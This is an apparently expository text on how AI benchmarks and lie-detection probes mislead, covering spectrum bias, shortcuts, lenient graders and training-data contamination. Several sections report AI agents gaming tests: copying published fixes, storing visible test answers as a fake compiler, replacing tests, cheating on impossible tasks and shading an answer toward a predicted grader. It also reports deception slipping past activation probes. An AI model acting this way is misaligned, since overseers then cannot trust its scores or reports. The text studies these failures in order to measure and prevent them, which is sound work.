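In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a probe, a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to detect lies. They trained it on activity recorded while the model processed plain factual statements under instructions to act as an honest or a deceptive person, then ran it on ten sets of honest and deceptive responses.

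The probe had an AUROC of 0.984, close to perfect, on a set in which the prompts openly told the model to lie. Its AUROC was only 0.374 on a set in which the model came under pressure to contradict facts it knew. That score is worse than guessing and means the probe usually rated honest answers as more suspicious than lies. The average over the ten sets was 0.689. A developer who had tested the probe only on the first set could have truthfully reported that it detected lies almost perfectly.

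The subtler lies were detectable in principle. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each set and tested it on the rest, its AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. Something in the model's activity separated lies from honest answers in those sets, though it may have been a quirk of the particular set. Matching the training instructions to the type of lie raised the average AUROC from 0.689 to 0.797. But they picked the best match for each set after seeing the scores, so 0.797 is an upper limit on what this approach would have achieved.

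Easy honest examples can also hide false alarms. Natarajan and colleagues note that probes of this kind often flag fiction and role-play as deceptive. A test whose honest half contains only plain factual answers will not reveal this.

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar drop with a harder kind of lie. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) first tested detectors on models whose prompts told or pressured them to lie about trivia, then on 13 models they had trained to behave in a hidden way and deny it. One kind acted on a belief that the user was female but claimed not to know the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors that relied on internal activity or answer probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the prompted lies and 0.50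 to 0.65 on the trained liars.

A fourth detector, a language model that read the suspect's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained liars. However, Cooney and colleagues had kept only responses whose reasoning showed clear signs of the hidden belief, to be sure that the model was lying. As they acknowledge, this made the remaining cases easy for a detector that reads reasoning but did not help the other three. The same items can be easy for one detector and hard for another, so a test may unintentionally favour one detector.

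### Spectrum bias in medicine

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago with diagnostic tests, which are also detectors. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many tests had looked promising at first but proved worthless. One reason, now called *spectrum bias*, was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range of patients. A blood test may easily separate people with advanced cancer from healthy volunteers, but a doctor needs it to separate early cancer from other illnesses with the same symptoms, which is much harder.

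In 1999 a team led by Jeroen Lijmer measured how much such choices matter, using 184 studies that evaluated 218 diagnostic tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a sick person tests positive divided by the odds that a person without the disease does. Studies that compared known patients with a separate control group found odds ratios three times as high as studies of the patients doctors would normally test (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5). Letting researchers interpret the final diagnosis when they knew the test result had a smaller effect, raising the ratio by a factor of 1.3. *Systematic reviews of evaluations of diagnostic and screening tests*, a guide to reviewing such research, singles out the control-group result as the most notable and gives a comparison of known cases with healthy people as its example of the faulty design.

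For example, a test that correctly identifies 80% of sick people and 80% of healthy people has an odds ratio of $4 \times 4 = 16$. Tripling that gives 48, which corresponds to about 87% on both measures. The easier comparison would therefore make the test's error rate seem to fall from 20% to about 13%.

The factor of three is an average, and individual tests vary widely. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes an analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants in which accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients who had symptoms. This must be an odds ratio or a similar measure, since a percentage could hardly rise that much. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out four studies with separate control groups did not materially change the results. But the five remaining studies gave an odds ratio of 280 with an interval from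 69 to 1,130, so a threefold bias could easily have gone undetected.

Some medical authors prefer the term "spectrum effect", because a figure from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group, just as the 96% is valid for the tax test's mix of questions.

### Reporting by difficulty and by expected use

In medicine, the remedy is to report accuracy separately for each kind of patient. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* reports that STARD, an initiative that sets standards for reporting diagnostic studies, has endorsed this. AI tests can likewise report a score for each band of difficulty, with the number of items in each. In the tax example, the examiner would publish "900 of 900 easy questions and 60 of 100 hard ones".

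A buyer can then weight the bands by the expected mix of use. If band $j$ makes up a share $w_j$ of the buyer's work, and the system scored $\hat{p}_j$ on $n_j$ items from it, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat{p}_{\text{use}} = \sum_j w_j\,\hat{p}_j, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\,\frac{\hat{p}_j(1-\hat{p}_j)}{n_j}}.$$

For A, with half the work hard, this gives 80% with a standard error of 2.45 points, hence the 4.8-point margin in the table.

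The mix of easy and hard questions can change which system is best. Imagine a system C that passes 98% of the easy questions and 70% of the hard ones. It scores 95.2% on the published test, which is lower than A, but at the firm where half the questions are hard, it scores 84% and beats A. The two systems score the same when one question in six is hard, so a buyer needs only a rough idea of the mix to choose correctly between them.

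To estimate the mix, the firm can pick 200 of its past questions at random and ask accountants to mark the hard ones by the test's rule. If half turn out to be hard, the standard error of that share is 3.5 points, and an error of that size moves A's expected score by only 1.4 points. Borrowing the weights from another firm is riskier. Grynets and colleagues made one configuration change to a system that sorts requests by what the user wants. The change raised accuracy by 4.6 points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 in a second, and had no effect in a third.

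An examiner who knows the mix early can also design a better test. With a total of 1,000 questions, as before, but 100 easy and 900 hard, A's margin on the hard questions would fall from 9.6 points to 3.2, and the margin on its 80% score would fall from 4.8 to about 1.6. In practice, hard questions cost more to write and check, so the improvement on the same budget would be smaller.

Deciding which items count as hard is the difficult step. Human judgement is an imperfect guide because, as Michael and colleagues point out, models do well on some tasks that people find difficult and badly on some that people find easy. Another model's ratings would reflect that model's biases. A measurable property is better where one exists, such as the width of the range in the life-expectancy questions or, for protein programs, a structure's similarity to the training data. Otherwise, the examiner can sort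 items by how well older systems outside the comparison did on them. The examiner has to set the rule before the test. Sorting the items afterwards by whether the tested systems passed them will put some unlucky failures in the hard band and make the systems look worse on hard items than they are.

Since each band needs enough items of its own, two or three bands, chosen because buyers' workloads differ in them, are usually enough.

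### Why a test should keep some easy items

Easy items are still worth keeping. Users expect a system to pass them every time, and one that fails 1% of them can cause a lot of trouble. If failures are independent, an automated job with 20 easy steps finishes without an error only 82% of the time when each step has a 99% chance of success, but 98% of the time when each has a 99.9% chance. Hard items can't distinguish a system that is 99% reliable on easy steps from one that is 99.9% reliable.

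After 900 easy items without a failure, the true failure rate on such items could still be as high as about 0.33%, the upper limit of a 95% interval. A firm that sends A 1,000 easy questions a week might therefore still get three wrong answers a week.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that Google researchers built for this purpose. It has 544 questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

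A stricter rule inevitably lowers scores somewhat. A model with a 97% chance on each try gets four in a row right 89% of the time if its failures are independent. The lower figure is more useful to someone planning to run the models unattended, though it doesn't mean they are worse than their single-try scores suggest. The stricter rule also widens the gaps between models. The top five were within about 2 points of each other on single tries but ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% on consistency. With each of the 136 families counted as one item, the margin of error on such a score is about 6 points, so neighbouring models in that range may not really differ.

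Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less there than on text. A buyer who needs a system to read forms or labels would learn more from these findings than from a single-try score of 97%.

### Items chosen because models failed them

The questions in Humanity's First Exam are easy for people, but Kelly and colleagues tried each starting question four times on each of five models and kept it only if any model made a mistake. A question that all five models pass 99.9% of the time has about a 2% chance of being kept, while one that they pass 80% of the time has a 99% chance. The benchmark therefore contains a far larger share of questions that models sometimes get wrong than everyday use does, and its scores understate how often these models handle simple requests correctly. The filter is sensible for finding weaknesses, since it avoids spending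 effort on questions that every model always passes, but it is a poor basis for a claim about the average simple request.

*Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of 2,500 expert questions, used a stricter filter. Its makers wanted a harder test because leading models already scored above 90% on popular benchmarks (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*). They tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. According to the University of Sydney (2026), this is why the first results looked so different from those on other tests. The low scores of early 2025 therefore partly reflected the filter. Some later improvement was likely even without any gain in ability, because a model that had failed a question by bad luck could pass it on another try.

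Selecting only questions that one system failed can reverse a ranking. Suppose someone builds a "hard" benchmark from the 40 tax questions that A got wrong. On the recorded answers, A scores 0% and B, which solved 15 of the 40, scores 37.5%, so B appears stronger although it did worse on the full test. Rerunning both systems would let A recover questions it had missed by chance, but A would still fail the ones it reliably gets wrong, and B would keep an advantage that comes entirely from the choice of questions. A fair comparison needs questions chosen without using either system's results.

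## Examples that can be passed without doing the task

A test item can look hard and still have a shortcut, a way to pass it without the ability its author meant to measure. Shortcuts differ from the easy items in the last section, which systems pass by doing the task, and from answers a model memorised in training.

A holdout set does not remove them. If the same people write the public and the holdout items in the same way, both sets will contain the same shortcuts, and the two scores will agree even though both are too high. Examiners therefore have to look for shortcuts directly. Four kinds are common:

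- The wording or the options give the answer away. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from videos, over half of the counting questions have the answer "2", according to Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*.
- The item includes an image that the system doesn't need. A model can estimate the height of a refrigerator in a picture from what it knows about refrigerators.
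- The automatic grader accepts wrong or empty work.
- The system can see the tests that will mark its program, and it writes a program that passes them and does little else.

### Removing the image or the question

The easiest check is to remove the part of each item that the system supposedly needs and rerun the test. Brown and colleagues removed the images from 847 multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of knowledge-heavy questions about images, and gave the questions to an older model, GPT-4o. It answered 52.3% of them correctly.

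Some of any "blind" score is luck, so the examiner should compare it with guessing. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark of the same type, commercial models averaged 51.5% without the images, while random guessing would give 25.9%. With the images they averaged 72.7%, so only 21 points of that score depended on seeing them. The paper attributes the rest mainly to exam technique, such as eliminating implausible options, rather than contamination. If a model can pass an item without the image, passing it is no evidence that the model can see, though the model may still use the image when it has one.

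Running the blind test several times helps separate lucky guesses from real shortcuts. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra three times on 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. Tossing a coin on 77 two-way questions would give about 67 correct at least once and about 10 correct all three times, so this benchmark seems to have very few reliable shortcuts. The wording did give some answers away. One question asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the blind model correctly guessed a flood and invented visual evidence that happened to match the picture.

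The examiner can also delete the question and keep the image and the answer options, as in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a paper on a Polish benchmark. If a system still beats chance, the options contain clues to the answer.

Blind tests measure only what a model can already guess. Brown and colleagues also measured what a model could learn to guess. They split a test into five parts, trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until they had scored every question. Training raised the model's score on VSI-Bench from 24.7% to 42.7%, although it never saw a video. Training made almost no difference on MMMU, so models that answer its questions blind probably rely on general knowledge. An ordinary blind test can miss learnable patterns completely. Before training, the model scored close to chance on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice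 questions and on MMStar, a benchmark whose makers had filtered out questions that models could answer blind. Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar.

Models can pick up such patterns without seeing the test itself. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions built from VSI-Bench's templates but with different scenes. Its VSI-Bench score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and 18.8 points without them. Anyone who saw only the first figure would have thought the model had become much better at spatial reasoning, and testing on new scenes would not have been enough to expose the mistake.

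They then removed the most predictable 54% of the questions. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, while its score with video fell less, from 57.1% to 48.7%. Removing the same number of questions at random did not change the difference between the two scores on average. The filtering also changed the mix of question types, so they released the result as a separate benchmark.

### Running a system that does nothing

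*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) audited ten popular benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. In one of them, τ-bench, agents handle customer requests. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes these if the agent leaves the bookings unchanged. An agent that returns only empty replies therefore scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent that used GPT-4o.

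The impossible tasks are worth including, because a good customer service agent has to refuse some requests, but pooling them with the others is a mistake. An agent that passed 90% of the impossible tasks and 10% of the rest would score about 40% overall and be almost useless to customers. Publishing a separate score for each group would make this obvious.

An empty submission can also pass because of a bug. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, found that an empty submission received full marks on WildClawBench. When they added a check that the submission was valid, its score fell to zero.

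Examiners can also run a system that deliberately attacks the grader. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without completing any task, because it had enough access to replace the tests. This proves that the benchmark was insecure, but not that any published score came from cheating. For this reason, Shao and colleagues ask separately whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit. An agent that opens a hidden answer file but ignores it has not inflated its score.

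### Trivial baselines and weak graders

A trivial baseline follows one crude rule, such as always giving the most common answer. On VSI-Bench, giving the most common answer for each type of question scores 34.0%. A video model given the videos scored 36.7% before extra training, so its score was weak evidence of spatial reasoning.

The best rule to try depends on how the designers made the items. In one test of causal reasoning, the program that generated the problems always listed causes before their effects. Shao and colleagues found that a method that relied on this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it. Shuffling the list would remove the shortcut.

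Trivial baselines can also expose a lenient grader. An agent that returned the whole database passed another 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks, because the grader only checked that the right text appeared somewhere in the reply. A less obvious weakness in KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics chips, was that its grader tried many random numbers but always in arrays of the same shape, so it passed programs that would fail on other shapes. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

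Let $p$ be the share of tasks that a system really solves, $\alpha$ the share of wrong solutions that the grader accepts, and $\beta$ the share of right solutions that it rejects. The reported score is then

$$p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha.$$

If the grader accepts 10% of wrong solutions and rejects no right ones, a system that solves 80% of the tasks scores 82%, and one that solves 40% scores 46%. A lenient grader therefore raises the scores of weak systems most, which narrows the differences between systems. Examiners can estimate $\alpha$, the rate at which the grader accepts wrong solutions, by submitting solutions they know are wrong. They can estimate $\beta$, the rate at which it rejects correct ones, by submitting correct solutions from several programmers. But an $\alpha$ measured on ordinary mistakes will be too low for a system that keeps trying until something passes.

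Many graders both pass bad work and fail good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark that keeps some whole repositories private. An automated review judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. Tests that let incomplete work pass were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks according to the automated review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Most of the other faults, such as tests that demand details missing from the instructions, make good work fail. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

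Datacurve reached a similar view. Its audit found that SWE-bench Pro's grader accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. Datacurve had an interest in the result because it makes a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. The audit also used a language model to judge which solutions were correct.

The problem extends well beyond coding. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported that 25.7% of the tasks had major faults in their instructions, environment or grading. That figure is rough, as only 58% of the agent's findings on one coding benchmark closely matched the maintainers' own repairs, though the maintainers had not looked for every fault.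 Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on two coding benchmarks by nearly 10%, so the faults there had lowered scores overall.

### Reading the transcripts of passes

The last check, reading transcripts, takes the most work. A transcript is the record of an agent's actions and any reasoning it wrote down. The examiner should start with the transcripts of passing attempts, since a shortcut inflates a score only by producing a pass.

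Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that the coding company Cursor used a language model to read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had found the published fix, usually on the web, instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted web access and removed the projects' history, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

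The share of copied fixes is a poor measure of inflation. For Opus, copied fixes account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14 points when web access was restricted. The model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the published fix. An examiner can tell from transcripts that a score is unreliable, but has to block the shortcut and rerun the test to measure the inflation. The rerun may overstate it, because restricting web access also removes documentation that a programmer could legitimately consult.

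An 87% score on this benchmark should have looked suspicious anyway, because OpenAI's audit implies that about a quarter of the tasks have faults that tend to make good solutions fail. A system without access to the fixes should fail many of those tasks.

Language models make mistakes when they read transcripts, so someone has to check a sample by hand. Shao and colleagues used a language model to audit 2,385 transcripts from agent benchmarks. On Frontier Science, a set of research problems, it flagged 67% of 494 passing runs, mostly for copying from the paper that contained the solution. In a hand-labelled sample, it caught 29 of 38 runs that had copied and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 that had not. The flagged share was far lower on most of the other benchmarks. For several of these, the researchers audited only runs that already looked suspicious, so those rates don't describe the whole benchmark.

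Anyone checking passed examples by hand should choose them at random. If none of 50 contains a shortcut, up to about 6% of all passed examples could still contain one.

Transcripts sometimes show a model trying to work out what the grader will accept. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports a keyword search of 2,544 transcripts from the open-source model Kimi K3 on biology tasks. About 61% referred to a grader, a reference solution or how the test was built, compared with 28% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 10% to 14% for the GPT-5.6 models. On tasks from which LatchBio had removed all mention of grading, K3 still reasoned about the evaluation in 29% of runs. The instructions for these tasks told it to write "finished" to a file, and in some runs it took this as a sign of an automated test.

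Reasoning about a grader becomes a shortcut only when it changes the answer. In LatchBio's example, K3 calculated a top value of 17.49 but reported 17.45, which fitted the answer it predicted the test's author wanted. Runs in which the model mentioned the evaluation tended to score lower, which LatchBio takes as a sign that its benchmarks resist such behaviour. Another explanation is that hard tasks lead to both more failures and longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention a grader. The comparison between models is also uncertain, since a model may reason about the grader without writing it down.

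### SpecBench: visible tests and hidden tests

Programmers often give a coding agent a set of tests and let it work until they pass. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far the resulting scores can be trusted. They wrote 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which covers a single feature. Hidden tests then combine the features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that it can join tables, group rows and filter groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The measure is the score gap,

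$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}.$$

In about 2,000 runs with several agents and models, every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but hidden-test scores varied widely. The gap between visible and hidden scores was larger on bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size (the paper's abstract gives 28). The fit has an $R^2$ of 0.21, so size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

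The most extreme case was a "compiler" consisting of a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their expected outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure selected the table because its visible score was higher.

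### Does the gap measure gaming or inability?

Zhao and colleagues say the gap measures "reward hacking", meaning that an agent satisfies the tests without doing what the user wants. They argue that a genuine program would pass both sets, because the specification requires everything in the hidden tests, and they supply a reference program for each task that passes both. But the reference programs show only that the hidden tests can be passed. An agent that tried honestly and fell short would also have a gap, because making features work together is harder than making each work alone.

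Four of their own examples show how little the size of a gap reveals about its cause:

| Program | Visible tests | Hidden tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database whose features don't work together | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

Zhao and colleagues say that the database was not a deliberate exploit. Such failures were common in the programs they inspected, and deliberate exploits were rare. Claude's C Compiler is even stronger evidence that a gap can appear without anyone gaming the visible tests. Its developers built it against a different collection of tests and never used SpecBench, yet it still had a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all of that gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected, which SpecBench's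 visible tests for this task did not cover.

Weaker models also had larger gaps, as expected if the gap mostly reflects inability. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler task grew by 25 points, and the gaps on several other tasks barely changed. They concluded that some of the combinations are "genuinely difficult to implement". The database result is uncertain because that task has only 11 hidden tests, so a 26-point change is about three tests.

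*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that SpecBench measures differences in test outcomes and does not directly observe agents storing answers or tampering with tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) used a more direct method in *ImpossibleBench*. They altered coding tests to contradict the written instructions and told agents to follow the instructions. An agent that does so must fail the tests, so a lack of ability cannot explain a pass.

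On this measure the trend was reversed, with more capable models generally cheating more. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 54% of the impossible tasks in one version of the test. However, newer Claude models cheated less than an older one, and some weak models may have tried to cheat and failed. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and report a faulty task, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%.

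SpecBench's gap therefore probably comes mostly from agents combining features badly, and partly from a few striking exploits. In either case, a buyer who wants working software has reason to distrust the visible score. The cause matters more to someone choosing a remedy, because a more capable model should combine features better but may also game tests better.

Examiners could separate the two causes by holding back some single-feature tests of the same kind as the visible ones. If $s_{\text{fresh}}$ is the score on those,

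$$\Delta = (s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{fresh}}) + (s_{\text{fresh}} - s_{\text{hidden}}).$$

The first bracket measures how closely the program fits the tests the agent saw, and the second measures the extra difficulty of combining features. The table of stored answers would also fail the fresh tests, so almost all of its gap would be in the first bracket. The database would probably pass most of them, so its gap would be in the second. SpecBench has 1,779 visible tests, and holding back half at random would leave about 890 fresh ones. That is enough to estimate the first bracket for the whole benchmark, but about 30 per task would be too few for most individual programs.

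## How test items reach the training data, and how much they inflate scores

The fake compiler in the last section was a stored table of test programs and their answers. A language model can acquire something similar without anyone intending it, because the web text it trains on includes published tests. An examiner who suspects contamination wants to know whether the model trained on the test items and, if so, how much this raised its score. Knowing whether it trained on them doesn't settle how much its score rose. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) points out that a model can train on an item without changing its response, while a short fact about a benchmark can change its responses and leave no matching text to find.

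### Routes into the training data

Test items most obviously reach the training data as exact copies. Benchmark makers publish the items, other people repost them, and developers' web crawlers collect the copies. Test items also turn up in the smaller collections that developers choose for the last stages of training. In *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. The data for reinforcement learning, a late stage in which a model earns rewards for good answers, contained exact copies of 70% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team had reported the model's score on ZebraLogic. Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can't run the same search on most models.

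A model can also train on the material a benchmark was built from. For coding tasks taken from open-source projects, the fixed code and its release notes stay online even if no one copies the benchmark.

Paraphrases and translations are harder to trace than exact copies. Some passages match a test item without being derived from it, because different people often invent the same exercise. One problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which programmers have written many times. Spiesberger and colleagues searched 1% of Olmo 3's general training text and all of its later training data for passages equivalent to test items. They found at least one for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in a set from the contest site Codeforces. Easier contest problems were more likely to have an equivalent.

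Developers may also generate synthetic training data in the style of a benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), by researchers at Xinxu AI and the group GAIR, calls this "benchmaxxing" and reserves "benchleaking" for cases in which the test items enter training. The two can overlap, because a model that writes the synthetic problems may have trained on the benchmark and may repeat some of its items.

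Finally, examiners can leak their own items. To test a model that runs on the developer's servers, they must send it the questions. If the developer keeps the logs and trains later models on them, the holdout questions become training data. The answers normally stay with the examiner, unless the examiner also uses the model for grading.

### Searching the training data

Anyone who has the training data can search it for text from the test items. The usual method is to cut each item into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and look for the same runs in the data. This gives false alarms when an item quotes a well-known passage, since the passage may be in the data without the question. It also misses many reworded or translated items, because changing every tenth word leaves no run of 13 intact, and a translation shares no runs with the original. Singh cites earlier research in which paraphrased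 and translated test items passed such filters and still helped models to overfit the benchmark.

Spiesberger and colleagues instead searched about 260 gigabytes of training text for passages similar in meaning to the test items. They used a model that turns each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A similar meaning does not prove that a passage is a copy. Most of the near matches for ZebraLogic were much easier puzzles, and the nearest matches for MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, were not duplicates. For the programming benchmarks, they therefore had a language model judge whether the closest matches were duplicates. They checked 190 of its judgements by hand and found that it occasionally missed duplicates and occasionally flagged passages that were not duplicates.

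A canary is a unique string of characters that a benchmark's makers put in every file. Developers can discard training documents that contain it, and an examiner can ask a finished model to recite it. A model that recites the string has trained on something that contained it, but this could have been a web page about the benchmark with no test items. A model that fails to recite it may still have trained on test items, because people who repost questions often leave the string out. Those copies also get past the developers' filter.

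### Looking for traces in the model

An examiner who can't see the training data has to look for traces of test items in the model. One approach measures how well the model predicts each item, since it should predict memorised text well. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) tried several such detectors on a model with 8 billion parameters that had trained on known numbers of copies of test items. The detectors reliably detected only items the model had seen many times. Their AUROC was at least 0.97 for items seen 64 times or more, and 0.66 to 0.79 for items seen 16 times. For items seen once it was 0.52 to 0.56, hardly better than guessing.

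The order of the items offers a cleaner test. If a benchmark's makers put the questions in random order, the examiner can compare the probability the model assigns to the published order with the probabilities it assigns to, for example, 999 random shuffles. If the model never saw the file, each of the 1,000 orders is equally likely to rank first, so flagging a model when the published order ranks first gives a false alarm rate of exactly one in a thousand. But the method misses a model that saw the same items in a different order.

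### Four base models and 20 benchmarks

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examines four public base models, which have been trained on general text but have not had the later training that produces an assistant. Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples and one test question, then stop it once it has answered. The researchers removed this stopping rule, so the model goes on to write more questions in the same format. A model that was not trained on the test should mostly make these questions up.

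Some of the models instead wrote out real questions from the same test set that had not been in their input. In one run, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a question from OpenBookQA, a school science test, then wrote 15 more. Fourteen matched test questions completely, including the options and correct answers, and were in the same order as in the test file. The model also reproduced a programming problem from HumanEval, including the misspelling "examble".

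Earlier versions of this method gave a model the first half of a question and asked for the rest, which the model might guess correctly. Here the input contained no part of the matching item. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model wrote out the whole question, all its options or accompanying text, and the reference answer together. They ignored differences in capitalization and spacing but did not accept paraphrases or different programs that solved the same problem.

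| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous pronouns) | 12.7% | 12.6% | 13.8% | 14.4% |
| HumanEval+ | 2.4% | 2.4% | 7.9% | 6.1% |

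The table gives the share of each test set that leaked under the strict rule, for six of the 20 benchmarks.

Matches on WinoGrande can be false positives. Its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word and have opposite answers, so a model given one can write the other without having seen it. All four models produce matches at nearly the same rate, including the two with few matches on other tests, and the researchers do not treat these matches as leaks.

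HumanEval+ shows the opposite error. It has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but different reference solutions. ERNIE reproduced the text of 98.8% of the problems, yet the strict rule counted only 6.1% as leaked, presumably because ERNIE had memorised the original solutions. A rate of zero therefore doesn't prove that a model had not trained on the test items. A model may also have trained on the items in another format, so the solved examples would not prompt it to recite them.

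### Marking every leaked item wrong

The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over the 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. MiMo lost 5.0 points, DeepSeek 1.5 and Hy3 1.3.

This penalty shows how much of a score came from leaked items, but it overstates the inflation because it also removes items that the model could have solved without the leak. On OpenBookQA, it cuts ERNIE's score from 98.6% to 14.2%. The other three models scored between 88% and 96% with no detected leaks, so ERNIE would probably have scored well above 14% if it had not seen the leaked items.

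The published figures allow a fairer comparison, because ERNIE's score on the unleaked items can be calculated from its adjusted score and the share of items that leaked.

| Benchmark | ERNIE's published score | Leaked items marked wrong | Unleaked items only | Other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Main | 59% | 33% | 50% | 48–51% |
| GSM8K | 91% | 17% | 87% | 72–85% |
| OpenBookQA | 99% | 14% | 97% | 88–96% |

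On GPQA-Main, ERNIE passed about 76% of the leaked items and 50% of the others, roughly what the other models scored. The leak therefore seems to have added about 9 points to its GPQA-Main score and, by the same comparison, about 5 points on GSM8K and 1 point on OpenBookQA. The OpenBookQA difference could easily be chance because only 73 unleaked items remain. All three estimates assume that leaked and unleaked items were equally hard, and they would be too low if the strict rule missed some leaks.

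### Kimi K3.1 and the hidden test rules

Agents show different signs of having trained on a test. Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro Recalls and Enforces Hidden Test Rules*, studied a Chinese model on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents do computer tasks without seeing the tests that grade their work. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes their main findings. In 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated a rule that existed only in the hidden tests as if it were part of its instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did this. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict such a rule, K3.1 kept applying the rule. This is the most telling result, because a model that had inferred the rule from the task should have stopped applying it.

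The GAIR researchers repeated the experiment on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with one attempt per task. Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63 tasks, and K3's did on 1. When the researchers instead wrote the opening of each model's reasoning to get it to list the instructions it had been given, the counts were 34 of 66 for K3.1 Pro and 6 of 66 for K3.

An automated judge made these counts, and some of the matches could be informed guesses. For a task that asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro listed the vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, but any choral musician could list similar ones. The match on a task about the radioactivity of food is less likely to be a guess. There was a physical reason to apply an extra correction to the result, and the model considered doing so, but it decided that its instructions forbade the correction. The instructions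 contained no such rule, and the uncorrected answer fell within the range that the hidden test accepts.

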